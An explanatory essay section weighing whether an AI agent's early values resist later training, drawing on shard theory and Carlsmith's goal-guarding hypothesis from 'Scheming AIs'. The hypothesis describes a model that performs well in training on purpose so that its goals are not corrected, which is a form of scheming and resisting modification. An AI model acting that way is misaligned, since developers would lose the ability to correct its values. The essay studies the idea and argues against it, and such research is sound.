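Earlier training can also have effects that don't show until later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports on language models that seemed equally capable and equally likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, but diverged in the next stage of training depending on the last text they had seen in pretraining.

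### Do early goals protect themselves?

Some researchers think that early values can influence later training, an idea that comes partly from Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from a research centre at Berkeley, the theory describes values as influences on decisions. Rewards build these influences, and particular situations activate them. If a friend's smile is rewarding, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with that friend. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to AI agents trained with reinforcement learning.

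On this view, an agent's early values influence its later experiences. An agent that has come to value keys will go where the keys are and get its rewards there, so it will seldom enter the rooms where it might learn to value something else. Like the agent that avoids the side door, it doesn't need to understand its own training for this to happen.

Joe Carlsmith considers a more deliberate form of protection in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Under what he calls the goal-guarding hypothesis, a model that tries to earn high reward during training is more likely to finish with goals that it would want promoted in future. A model that cared about keys and understood its situation might then open chests diligently so that training would not change its interest in keys. In effect, it would be making sure that keys and chests always went together. Its goals might "crystallise", since training has little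 to correct in a model that already earns as much reward as possible. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had seen such behaviour arise naturally in an AI, but he thought experiments could test the hypothesis.

The main reply is that training keeps changing any behaviour that reduces reward. An agent that detours to collect useless keys opens fewer chests in the same time, so training will favour versions of it that skip the detours. The same applies to a model that works out how to protect its goals, if doing so makes it even slightly worse at the task.

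Shard theory's version works only if an agent's own choices control much of its training data and the agent rarely explores. This is plausible for an agent that wanders through a maze, but less so for a language model, because its developers choose its tasks and it can't avoid them. It may still never try a certain kind of answer, though. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied such cases with small language models whose initial expectations the researchers could set exactly. Training on outcomes can strengthen an alternative only if the model sometimes tries it and succeeds. If a model tries something on 1% of its attempts, about 92% of batches of eight attempts won't include it. But the study also found that this kind of training made agents "decisive, not stubborn", which is some evidence against the idea that reward training generally entrenches old expectations.

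Carlsmith's version has stricter requirements. The model must have goals that extend beyond the current task, know that it is in training, and be right that scoring well will protect those goals. The last condition is the most doubtful. Rewards vary from one attempt to the next, so training keeps adjusting even a successful model. Those adjustments strengthen whatever produced the better attempts, which could be a direct interest in opening chests rather than a plan to protect an interest in keys.

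The reply holds only if later training includes situations where acting on the old value lowers reward, the agent acts on it in those situations, and its network can still learn. The reward must also track the end rather than the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning a reward from people often fail to meet this last condition, because they give high reward to situations in which a person merely expects good results later. For example, if people approve whenever an agent finds a key, the learned reward may treat finding keys as good in itself. Further training would then strengthen the agent's interest in keys. The paper gives a simple example in which treating a means as an end leads to very bad outcomes.

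So far, experiments support the reply when researchers supplied the contrary evidence. The rats pressed less once the spoiled food returned, and the CoinRun agents improved greatly when a few coins were misplaced during training. Brown and Young's agents kept their old values when training didn't contradict those values. However, none of these learners was trying to protect its goals, so the experiments provide little evidence about Carlsmith's version.

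To test directly whether early values resist change, researchers could train some agents to value keys early and others to value them later, until both groups valued keys equally. Both groups would then play games in which collecting useless keys wastes time. Useless keys would be common for some agents and rare for others. If early values resist change, the agents that learned to value keys early should collect more useless ones before they stop collecting them.
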